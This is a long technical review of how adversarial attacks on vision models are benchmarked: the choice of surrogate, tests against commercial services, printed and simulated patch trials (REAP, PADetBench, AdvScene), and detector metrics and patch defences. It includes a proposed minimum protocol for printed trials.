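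Reporting each attack at its best iteration would overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because only a tester can measure the attack's success on the victim after every iteration and see the peak. It would be fairer to choose the number of iterations on separate victims and images, then use it unchanged in the final test. The full curve of success by iteration is also worth publishing, because it shows whether an attack was still improving when it was stopped.

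### Defended surrogates

Wang and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most attacks, even when the victim was defended. Fenaux and colleagues tested whether this choice makes defended models look safer than they are. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They built the adversarial examples on both undefended and defended surrogates. The table gives the victims' average error as a percentage. The defended surrogate has the median robustness of the defended models they collected.

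| Victims | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

Attacks did better when the surrogate matched the victim. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM, added 17.19 points to the ordinary error, while the best from undefended surrogates, OPS, added 4.61.

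For ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues give a factor of 2.15, from a game-theory calculation in which the defender sometimes uses an undefended model so that the attacker can't predict which model it will face. Comparing the best attacks directly gives a similar factor of about 2.2, since OPS added 3.67 points from undefended surrogates and VNI-FGSM added 8.07 from the median defended surrogate.

These factors apply only to the errors the attacks added. Total error on the defended ImageNet models rose from 32.0% to 36.4%, so the models still classified most images correctly. The budget of 4/255 was also a quarter of what Wang and colleagues used.

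The choice of surrogate also changed the ranking. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, OPS fell from first place to fifth when the surrogate was the median defended model. Its lead in Wang and colleagues' benchmark may therefore depend partly on the standard surrogate.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives stronger evidence at ε = 16/255. It tests attacks from four surrogate architectures on eight victim architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. On 2,000 ImageNet images, adversarially trained victims kept an average accuracy of 48.09% when the surrogates were standard models and 13.16% when the surrogates were adversarially trained.

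The two studies disagree about undefended victims. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained surrogates were better against these too, cutting accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for standard surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates did much worse against undefended victims. The larger budget could explain some of the difference, as could the momentum attack that *Defense That Attacks* uses throughout its transfer test. Its robust models also all had the same training procedure, whereas Fenaux and colleagues collected theirs from many different papers.

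TA-Bench suggests that whether an adversarially trained surrogate helps depends on the attack. With plain I-FGSM, replacing the standard ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one lowered the accuracy of undefended victims from 87.8% to 47.5%. With the stronger combination of momentum and random alterations, the same replacement raised their accuracy from 35.7% to 43.0%.

Fenaux and colleagues drew ten surrogates from across the range of defended CIFAR-10 models and found no consistent relationship between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred. A benchmark with defended victims should therefore include at least one defended surrogate, but that surrogate need not be the most robust model available.

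### Commercial services as victims

All of these victims are research models, and most were trained on the same data as the surrogate. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) instead tested four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun. Outsiders do not know the architecture or training data of these services, or even their full lists of labels.

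Mao and colleagues first had to decide what counts as an error. A service usually returns several labels with separate confidence scores. For a picture of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. All three are correct, but a test that uses only the top label would record an error before any attack. They therefore adapted the usual measures to multiple labels and mismatched label sets.

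One study combined surrogate models, training methods and attacks into 180 settings, and tested each on 200 images for object recognition and 200 for gender classification. The attacks did poorly on average, but some settings were fairly reliable, such as those using FGSM for object recognition. The 36,000 altered images per task amount to fewer than 36,000 independent tests, because they all derive from the same 200 originals.

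Some conclusions from laboratory tests held up and others did not. Single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, just as FGSM beat I-FGSM in the corrected averages. But none of the nine attacks used momentum, and MI-FGSM, which does, beats FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so the finding may not apply to newer iterative attacks.

Earlier laboratory work had found that adversarial examples built on VGG models transferred best, but no architecture did so consistently against the commercial services. Simpler surrogates were not always better, since a network of intermediate depth could outperform both shallower and deeper ones.

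Mao and colleagues also found that success was much more closely related to the ℓ2 size of a change than to its ℓ∞ size. This may help explain why FGSM did well. It moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, which makes its ℓ2 change almost as large as the ℓ∞ limit allows, while an iterative attack often leaves many pixels closer to their original values. Because two attacks with the same ε can make changes of quite different ℓ2 sizes, a comparison of transfer attacks should also report the average ℓ2 norm.

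The services have had years to change since this study, so its success rates describe them only as they were then. Defining an error is still difficult, and a new test of commercial services would have to solve that problem again.

### Which attacks belong in the same table

Wang and colleagues advise grouping transfer attacks by technique, which suits a researcher who has invented a new way of transforming images and wants to know whether it improves on earlier ones. Suya and colleagues advise grouping them by threat model, which suits someone who wants to know how much damage an attacker could do with a downloaded ResNet-50 and no queries. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the strongest attack transforms the image or uses a new loss.

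Grouping attacks by what they modify can hide differences in what the attacker needs. Wang and colleagues put SGM (46.5%) and DRA (86.4%) in the same category because both modify the surrogate. SGM only changes how gradients flow through a trained model, while DRA fine-tunes the model, which requires training data. Some of the 40-point gap may therefore come from the attacker having more resources. The same table mixes attacks built on ResNet-50 with attacks built on a Vision Transformer.

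The threat-model grouping allows a direct comparison of OPS and VMI-FGSM, since both need only a pretrained surrogate. OPS performs much better, but the comparison does not show whether variance tuning would strengthen OPS.

The technique categories are also open to dispute. Wang and colleagues class variance tuning as a gradient-based method, but a simple baseline that randomly alters the image beat it in TA-Bench. A comparison limited to gradient-based attacks could have missed that baseline.

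The threat model should determine which complete attacks to compare when choosing or ranking them. Measuring what a single technique contributes requires a separate test, adding the technique to the strongest attack available under the same threat model and with the same number of gradient computations. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues found that the benefit of NAA, which disrupts important features in the middle layers, depended on the attack they added it to. Adding it to plain I-FGSM lowered the victims' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%, but adding it to their strong combination of momentum and random alterations changed accuracy only from 42.4% to 42.6%.

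## Comparing physical attacks

In a physical attack, the attacker controls only the pattern on an object, and the pixels that reach the model also depend on the printer, the light and the camera. Most physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern placed on an object or in a scene, though Wei and colleagues also describe attacks that modify the camera.

### From the image file to the camera

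The attacker usually begins on a computer, by optimising the patch δ to work on average over many scenes and conditions:

maximise the average of L(f(A(δ, x, t)), y) over scenes x and transformations t

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises a patch across random changes in properties such as rotation, size and brightness, which are applied before the patch is inserted into the scene. A patch optimised for rotations of up to 15° may fail at 30°, so a comparison should state the range of transformations used to optimise each patch.

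Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so many attacks include a non-printability score, which penalises colours far from a fixed reference set. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours on their own printer, then restricted a patch for vehicle roofs to the scanned colours. This patch did better than one restricted to an evenly spaced set of colours against three of six standard segmentation models, but worse against two of four detectors. Restricting an attack to printable colours therefore doesn't always weaken it, and the effect depends on the target model.

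Distance determines how much of the pattern reaches the model. If a patch has R printed dots along a side of s metres, and each image pixel covers g metres of the scene, then

dots per image pixel = R × g / s

Shrestha and colleagues used R = 256, s = 2.0 m and g = 0.056 m, which gives 7.17 dots per pixel. The patch is only about 36 pixels across in the image, and the camera averages away any finer detail.

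Enlarging a patch for printing can also make it ineffective. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), patches that worked digitally failed when printed on paper up to four feet wide, about 40 times their original scale. The researchers object that the digital and printed tests used different images. A fair comparison would paste the digital patch into photographs from the site of the printed trial.

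Placement and angle also affect how well a patch works. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested printed patches indoors and repeated the tests digitally. One patch still worked when rotated up to 40° about two axes but lost its effect beyond 20° about the third. The digital version was stronger, but size and rotation affected both versions similarly.

Light was much harder to imitate. When Schack and colleagues coloured the scene with a lamp, the detector's mean average precision with the printed patch was 0.40 in one example. They then trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best matched the lamp. Mean average precision in the digital version was only 0.14, so the digital test made the patch look much more harmful than it was. The digital patch also worked at every brightness they tried, but the printed one stopped working when the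 camera overexposed the scene.

Changing the light bulb can reverse the result of a physical attack. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) tried to hide a vase from a detector with small printed patches on a sheet of Plexiglas. With one patch and the vase 15 inches behind the sheet, the detector found the vase in 1 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under an LED bulb.

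Researchers disagree about which step weakens physical attacks most. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed stickers lowered it only to 0.90. The researchers attribute this partly to printing, because 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure does not measure how large the differences were.

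*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) attributes more of the loss in effectiveness to the camera. The researchers made "paper dolls" by dressing printed images in paper patches, then photographed them. The patches worked less well than in digital simulations even though the printouts looked faithful, which suggested that camera processing, pixelation and compression had weakened them. Each explanation could be right for the equipment used in its study. A tester can separate printing losses from camera losses by giving the model the original file, a scan of the print and a photograph of the print.

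### Four ways to test a patch

Testers can print a patch or simulate some of the steps. Realistic rendering, unlike simple pasting, matches the patch to the perspective and lighting of each photograph.

| Test | Control | Realism | Sample size | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting onto photographs | patch only | low, as the patch may not fit the scene | thousands of images | exact with the same code |
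| Realistic rendering on photographs | patch only | real scenes, estimated light | thousands of images | exact with the same code |
| Full simulation | patch, weather, distance and angle | artificial scenes and objects | thousands of images, but often few objects | exact with the same settings |
| Printed trial | partial, best in a laboratory | highest | usually a few objects or people | poor unless the equipment is fixed |

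Trials with printed patches provide the most direct evidence about a real attack, but they are often the worst way to rank two attacks. If one team photographs its patch on a cloudy morning and another photographs a different patch at noon, the difference in results could be due to lighting. Digital tests can put every patch under identical conditions, but the resulting ranking is useful only if it also holds for printed patches.

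### REAP and the problem with synthetic signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, used realistic rendering to test patches on 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. To place a patch on a sign, their software does the following:

1. It finds the sign's outline and fits a polygon or an ellipse to it.
2. It uses four points on the outline to work out the perspective, so that the patch tilts with the sign. Triangular signs provide only three points and get a simpler transformation.
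3. It adjusts the patch to the light by replacing each pixel value P with αP + β.

The software sets β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55, then β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. Black parts of the patch become 0.15 and white parts become 0.55, so the patch looks as dull as the sign.

Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch. The perspective method placed the corners of the patch more accurately than two simpler methods. The lighting method had a typical error of 0.110 in pixel value, about as good as the best alternative. The check covered only the patch's appearance, not whether a detector made the same mistakes on the rendered and photographed patches.

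For comparison, Hingun and colleagues built a simpler test by pasting a clean drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. They grouped the real signs into 11 classes by shape and size, and made one patch per class for each detector. The table gives the success rates of a 10-by-10-inch patch, as percentages of the signs that the detector found without a patch. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or puts it in the wrong class.

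| Detector | Synthetic signs | Realistic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 |

The synthetic test overestimated every success rate, which alone would do little harm to a comparison. If it always doubled the true rate, readers could recover that rate by halving the figures, and the ranking would stay the same.

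The size of the error also varies between models, which is a more serious problem. The undefended Faster R-CNN and the adversarially trained YOLOF look almost equally vulnerable on synthetic signs, at 73.1% and 73.4%, but on realistic signs the patch succeeds three times as often against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOF. Applying a single correction to the synthetic results could not recover that difference.

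The results for individual sign classes show a similar problem. Hingun and colleagues conclude that the synthetic and realistic rates have no clear relationship, and that the rankings of the classes do not match. That seems too strong for Faster R-CNN, since the Spearman correlation between the two rankings works out at about 0.87. But attacks succeed so often in the synthetic test that it can't separate many of the classes, so it is very little help in deciding which signs most need protection. Against the undefended YOLOF, the synthetic success rate is 100.0% for seven of the 11 classes, while the realistic rates for these seven range from 25.4% for circles to 89.0% for small diamonds.

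Physical size explains some of the variation. Against Faster R-CNN, the patch succeeded on 89.1% of small diamond signs and 6.1% of large ones. The patch covers more than twice as large a share of the small sign as of the large one, but the detector may also have confused the two sizes, which counts as a success. The sizes are estimates, because Hingun and colleagues couldn't tell a sign's size from the photographs and had to assume one size per class. Stop signs, for example, can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide.

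The averages can also be misleading because they give each class equal weight. More than half the signs are circles, on which the patch did fairly badly. Weighting the classes by their number of signs would lower the Faster R-CNN average from 39.2% to about 32%.

Weighting classes equally can also affect a comparison of attacks. Hingun and colleagues tested two attacks, RP2 and DPatch, and found no significant difference overall. With the same optimiser, RP2 led DPatch against YOLOF by 45.4% to 38.9%, but well over half of that lead came from pentagons, a class of only 133 signs.

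### What the REAP threat model leaves out

Hingun and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the detector's weights and makes a single patch to use on every sign of a class. The weights give this attacker an advantage that many real attackers lack. Using one patch for a whole class is a disadvantage, but this restriction is realistic for someone who wants to print many copies of a sticker.

The results therefore don't show how well a patch would work if the attacker didn't have the model's weights, or how well someone could attack one particular sign. Designing a separate patch for each photographed sign raised the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. Hingun and colleagues call this an upper bound for any attacker, but they optimized these patches for only 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for the class-wide patches, so stronger patches may exist.

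The class-wide search may also have missed better patches. A patch built on the adversarially trained YOLOF succeeded on 7.0% of signs when transferred to the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, while the patch built with that detector's own weights succeeded on 5.1%. The low success rates against defended detectors may therefore be partly due to weak attacks. Hingun and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on this apparent robustness.

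### Testing many attacks in a simulator

REAP varies the patch on a fixed photograph, so it can't be used to test the effect of moving a camera around one object. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this with the driving simulator CARLA, and covers 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. The main test has 7,200 images per attack, which combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. The conditions are the same for every attack, and the control sets use either no pattern or random noise.

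The definition of success differs from the one in REAP. Lian and colleagues calculate

success rate = 1 − (recall under attack / recall without attack)

where recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If recall falls from 80% to 60%, the success rate is 25%. In this calculation, an object that the detector finds only with the pattern cancels out one that it loses. REAP follows individual signs, so its success rate has no such cancellation.

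Attacks on vehicles did much better than attacks on people. They cut the average recall of some detectors by up to 50%, while attacks on people cut it by less than 20%. One vehicle attack, ACTIVE, had success rates above 70% against some detectors, while most attacks on people stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that the stronger vehicle attacks were designed for three-dimensional objects, whereas most attacks on people use flat patches.

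The area covered may also matter, since some vehicle attacks repaint the whole car. Shrestha and colleagues treat full-body camouflage as a different threat model from a flat decal, which is a good reason to put the two in separate tables.

Many attacks also did worse in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues cite their newer detectors and wider range of conditions as reasons. The simulator could also be a cause, but their main results don't include printed patches, which would show whether it is. The 7,200 images also show only three objects in three places, which limits their variety.

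### Following one patch through a real scene

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. They then optimise a patch for one view, attach it to the object in the reconstruction, and render the scene from other positions without changing the patch. They use these renders to map the distances and angles at which the attack works.

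Unlike Hingun and colleagues, they checked whether the model made similar mistakes on real and rendered patches. They built seven scenes around objects such as a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 images per scene. They photographed the printed patch and rendered the digital one from the same camera positions. For comparison, they pasted a suitably tilted patch onto renders of the clean scene. The table gives the percentage success rates of a targeted attack on an image classifier.

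| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
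| All | | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Yuan and Zhang call the overall match 99.30% consistent because the averages for AdvScene and the printed patch differ by only 0.7 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so this figure does not mean that the model gave the same answer on 99.30% of image pairs. The pasted patch scores 93.54% by the same measure, even though it is wrong by 60 points at close range and steep angles.

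Mean absolute error is a better measure of accuracy. Over the eight rows, it is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the pasted patch. AdvScene is more accurate overall, but beyond 3 m it overestimates the printed patch's success by about 15 to 17 points, and the pasted patch gives a closer estimate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that reconstruction errors matter more when the object takes up fewer pixels.

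They then tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They varied nine camera settings one at a time, with 91 values for each setting and three noisy versions of each value, making 2,457 views per scene. For attacks that didn't target a specific label, they subtracted the failures that also occurred without a patch.

A patch that worked in the original view often failed after a modest change in distance or angle. Of the design techniques tested, only EOT greatly widened the range of views in which an attack worked, and most of the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation and perspective. Penalties for unprintable colours or rough patterns made little difference. If two new attacks use different EOT settings, a comparison may therefore reflect those settings more than the attacks' other new features.

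The results for driving scenes are less well supported than those for single objects. The printed check used a classifier, while the driving tests used detectors. Cars also usually see signs from more than 3 m away, where the reconstruction was least accurate in the check. Yuan and Zhang did not test changes in lighting, weather or printing, so AdvScene can't replace a printed trial for testing those conditions.

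### Laboratory trials and their controls

Printed trials become much more useful when the tester controls the conditions. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero fixed the camera's exposure, focus and white balance, then tested every patch in 20 combinations of distance, position and bulb. They recorded 500 frames for each combination. They scored a patch by how much it reduced the share of frames in which the detector found the vase, compared with no patch:

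| Patch | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on two image collections | 0.536 |
| Trained on ImageNet, two-part objective | 0.424 |
| Plain white paper | 0.241 |
| Trained on ImageNet, one-part objective | 0.135 |

A square of white paper beat one of the three adversarial patches and achieved 45% of the best patch's score, presumably by blocking part of the vase. Without the white patch for comparison, researchers would have attributed all of that effect to the adversarial pattern. Shrestha and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent success of attacks on vehicle detectors came from placing any object of that size on the roof.

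The unpatched control was just as important because it showed that the white patch helped the detector. With the vase 1 inch behind the Plexiglas under the LED bulb, the detector never found it without a patch but found it in every frame with the white one.

The 500 frames in each combination provide much less evidence than 500 separate trials would, because frames of a still scene are nearly identical. In 14 of the 20 combinations with the white patch, the detector found the vase in either all 500 frames or none. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 20 than to 10,000.

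Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, displayed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, which made it easier to compare several patches in exactly the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down, and included a blank screen and a random pattern as controls. Their new patches beat an established one at most distances and angles. However, some results changed sharply from one position to the next instead of falling smoothly with distance, so a test at only one or two distances could easily have misidentified the best patch.

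A screen emits its own light and uses no ink, so this protocol can't reveal printing problems. It is a good way to choose which patches to print. Bagley and colleagues also physically tested their patches on detectors they hadn't used to design them, but left out the results because the patches transferred too poorly.

Other recent work still uses printed patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports results for 24 × 24 cm patches by distance and angle. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes patches printed on 160 gsm coated paper, placed on or around vehicles, and photographed from heights of about 40 m and 60 m in sun and shade. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the aerial tests showed a large gap between the patches' digital and physical effectiveness.

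The printed trial by Shrestha and colleagues shows how to report a failure. They detected no physical effect, but calculated that the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%. Zero successes in 21 independent trials would give the same upper bound at one-sided 95% confidence. Since the success rate in simulation was 12.1%, the trial was too small to show whether printing had weakened the attack. Without the bound, readers might have taken the result as proof that the patch doesn't work.

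### Trials with people

Attacks on person detectors and face recognition add another source of variation, because people differ in height, build, skin and how they wear clothes. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano et al., 2020) examined seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing, patches and glasses. Six had between one and ten participants, and the seventh did not give a number. Four of the seven reported no demographic information. Many of the researchers whom Albert and colleagues contacted for details had tested the attacks on themselves, friends or colleagues.

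None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. Albert and colleagues also worried about people who might rely on the results. Activists had asked several members of the team about using such attacks in dangerous situations, where someone could be arrested if their shirt failed to hide them. They recommend recruiting more varied participants, especially from groups that face heavy surveillance, and documenting the methods well enough for others to repeat them.

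The samples are too small to support broad claims. If a patch hides all five participants, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 57% to 100%.

Albert and colleagues paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, so their seven papers may not represent the field even in 2020. Bagley and colleagues later addressed the criticism about consent, but not the one about sample size and variety. They obtained informed consent for their trials with real people, and their cut-outs allow repeated tests without participants. But they do not state how many people took part or describe them, and the cut-outs show five men and one woman. They also warn that scores from the trials with people can't be compared frame by frame, because nobody can repeat a pose exactly.

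### A minimum protocol

A printed comparison of two attacks should include at least the following:

1. **Controls.** Test the object with no patch and with a random patch of the same size, in the same position. A plain white patch is a useful addition.
2. **Physical size.** Give the size of the patch and the object in centimetres, and name the printer and paper. Every patch should have the same area and use the same materials.
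3. **A fixed grid.** Choose the distances, angles and lights before seeing any results, and test every patch at every point.
4. **Repeated prints.** Print each patch at least three times and attach each copy separately, so that one bad print or crooked placement can't decide the result.
5. **Camera settings.** Record the camera model, resolution and exposure. Fixed exposure makes the test easier to repeat, while automatic exposure may be closer to how the camera works in use.
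6. **Results per condition.** Publish the outcome for each print at each point of the grid, along with the controls, before calculating any average.

Such a test can fit into a day. Four distances, five angles and two lighting setups make 40 conditions. Recording three prints each of two attacks and a random patch in every condition takes 360 recordings, and the unpatched object adds 40. At one minute each, the 400 recordings take just under seven hours, plus the time to change patches and move the camera. If daylight reaches the scene, alternating between the attacks keeps one from getting all the morning light.

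Each recording should count as one trial, however many frames it contains. The tester might count a trial as a success if the detector misses the object in more than half the frames, provided this rule is set in advance. Subtracting the random patch's success rate from the adversarial patch's success rate estimates how much the adversarial pattern adds.

These 400 recordings would still show only one object. To support a claim about stop signs or pedestrians in general, testers would need to repeat the grid with several signs or people. If they are short of time, they would probably learn more from a second object than from a fifth angle.

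## Comparing attacks on detectors, segmentation and vision-language models

The outputs of detectors, segmentation models and vision-language models can be partly wrong, so testers have to decide which errors count as a successful attack. That decision can change which attack looks strongest.

### What counts as an error in a detector

A detector drops boxes whose confidence score is below a threshold and removes near-duplicates before reporting the rest. If a patch cuts the score of a pedestrian's box from 0.95 to 0.45, the detector drops the box at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.4.

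Testers compare each remaining box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A shift of 20 pixels would lower it to 0.33. In most tests, a box counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5.

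Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes.

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) distinguishes vanishing attacks, which hide an object, from mislabelling attacks, which give it the wrong label, and fabrication attacks, which make the detector report an object that isn't there. Average precision (AP) can miss fabrication completely. If a detector gives the only real pedestrian in an image a score of 0.95 and ten invented ones 0.90, its AP on that image is still 1, because the precision-recall curve reaches full recall before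 the first false box appears. A car might still brake for all ten invented pedestrians, so a comparison should count missed objects, wrong labels and invented boxes separately.

### When average precision exaggerates an attack

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that average precision (AP) makes patches look more dangerous than they are. For example, a detector might draw one exact box around a pedestrian, for an AP of 1. With a patch on the pedestrian's chest, it draws two "person" boxes, one around the head with an IoU of 0.2 and one around the lower body with an IoU of 0.45. Neither reaches the 0.5 threshold, so both count as false detections and the pedestrian counts as missed. Precision, recall and AP all fall to 0, although the detector still reports a person there.

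The usual success rate for detectors, the share of real objects without a matching box, has the same problem and would be 100% here.

Cao and colleagues propose the practical attack success rate (PASR). They count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the pedestrian's true box at all, and they count an attack on an image as successful if it hides at least one pedestrian. By this measure, the attack in the example above fails.

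The ranking of attacks depends heavily on the measure used. The table gives some of the results against the detector Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. The four adversarial patches come from attacks on a different detector, YOLO v2.

| Patch | mAP (lower is a stronger attack) | Usual success rate | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| AdvTshirt | 62.86 | 36.50 | 44.91 |
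| NAP | 65.01 | 34.42 | 43.06 |
| T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| P³A | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

Of the 14 attacks tested, T-SEA ranks second by mAP, fifth by the usual success rate and last by PASR, only 3 points above random noise. Much of its effect on mAP therefore seems to come from extra or badly fitting boxes.

P³A is Cao and colleagues' own attack, and its loss function includes the IoU, so a measure based on overlap suits it. But it also did best on the other two measures here, and it doesn't always score highest on PASR. In a test using patches built on YOLO v3 and images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, P³A lowered mAP much further than T-SEA did (to 24.27 against 47.77) but had a lower PASR (31.62 against 38.88).

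PASR makes crowded datasets look more vulnerable. If a patch hides each pedestrian with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 10% of images with one pedestrian and 65% of images with ten. For the same reason, PASR can exceed the usual success rate, as it does for random noise, even though its test for each pedestrian is stricter.

Cao and colleagues justify the rule by pointing to safety standards under which a car may not miss even one pedestrian in a test. However, their formula gives a distant person on the pavement the same weight as somebody in front of the car. The overlap rule can also understate an attack's success, because the attack counts as a failure if a nearby person's box overlaps a hidden pedestrian's box by one pixel. The formula as written doesn't include the label, so a box around a parked car would have the same effect.

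PASR's main assumption is that a car would slow down for a small or badly placed box. Cao and colleagues did not test this with a driving system, but they filmed a pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 km/h and measured the longest unbroken time the detector missed the pedestrian. This was 2.30 seconds with P³A and at most 0.40 seconds with three older patches. Duration is a sensible measure for video, but one pedestrian on one road is very little evidence.

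Until someone tests how cars respond to inaccurate bounding boxes, a paper could report the share of pedestrians missed at several IoU thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and include a random patch as a control. Readers could then see how much of an attack's success depends on the threshold.

### A unified test of patch defences

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests of defences used different settings, attacks and patch positions. Some tests scored a defence by how accurately it located the patch instead of whether the detector found the person again, and many left out running time.

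Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They made 94 patches, either to hide people or to make the detector detect objects that weren't there, and pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. The table lists the AP for people under hiding attacks, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for six of the nine defences with no mathematical guarantee. The average AP without a defence is 30.74.

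| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |

The top three defences are almost tied on average, but NutNet has a much better worst case. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. On YOLOv7, the detector the patches had weakened least, NutNet made detection worse, lowering the average AP from 65.14 to 63.66.

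NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average at it, left attackers with the lowest success rate. Against the TC-EGA attack, PAD's masks had an IoU of 21% with the real patches and NAPGuard's had 49%, yet AP was higher with PAD (72.78 against 68.20). A defence may only need to cover part of a patch to disable it, and a well-placed mask doesn't guarantee that the detector will find the person. Zheng, Sun and colleagues recommend AP instead because it agrees closely with defence performance. That agreement is to be expected, since their measures of performance depend on the same matched boxes. AP is a better measure than patch location, but it still counts a pedestrian with two badly fitting boxes as missed.

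Some attacks use patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog. Earlier researchers thought these patches were hard to remove because their fine detail blends into the surroundings. Zheng, Sun and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and other patches, and attribute the difficulty to the defences' limited training data. Retraining three defences on the new images raised AP by an average of 15.09 points. This fits their explanation, but more varied training data might have helped even if the explanation were wrong.

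These patches are hard to locate, but they aren't necessarily the strongest attacks. NAPGuard raised AP by 42.64 points against T-SEA and only 7.78 against GNAP, a natural-looking patch. But AP without a defence was 36.57 under T-SEA and 73.48 under GNAP, so there was much less damage to repair. With each of the six defences in the breakdown by attack, AP was higher under GNAP than under T-SEA. A comparison of attacks should use AP after the defence, not the improvement.

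**Adaptive attacks.** Most of the defences did much worse against attacks designed for them. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng, Sun and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to its complex model, which makes gradient-based attacks hard to optimise. PAD could therefore still fail against an attack that doesn't need good gradients.

The benchmark's images are also small, at 416 × 416 pixels. When Cao and colleagues tested PAD on larger street photographs, it lowered P³A's PASR on two driving datasets but raised it on two others, from 38.37% to 50.68% in one case. PAD sometimes mistook other parts of the scene for patches.

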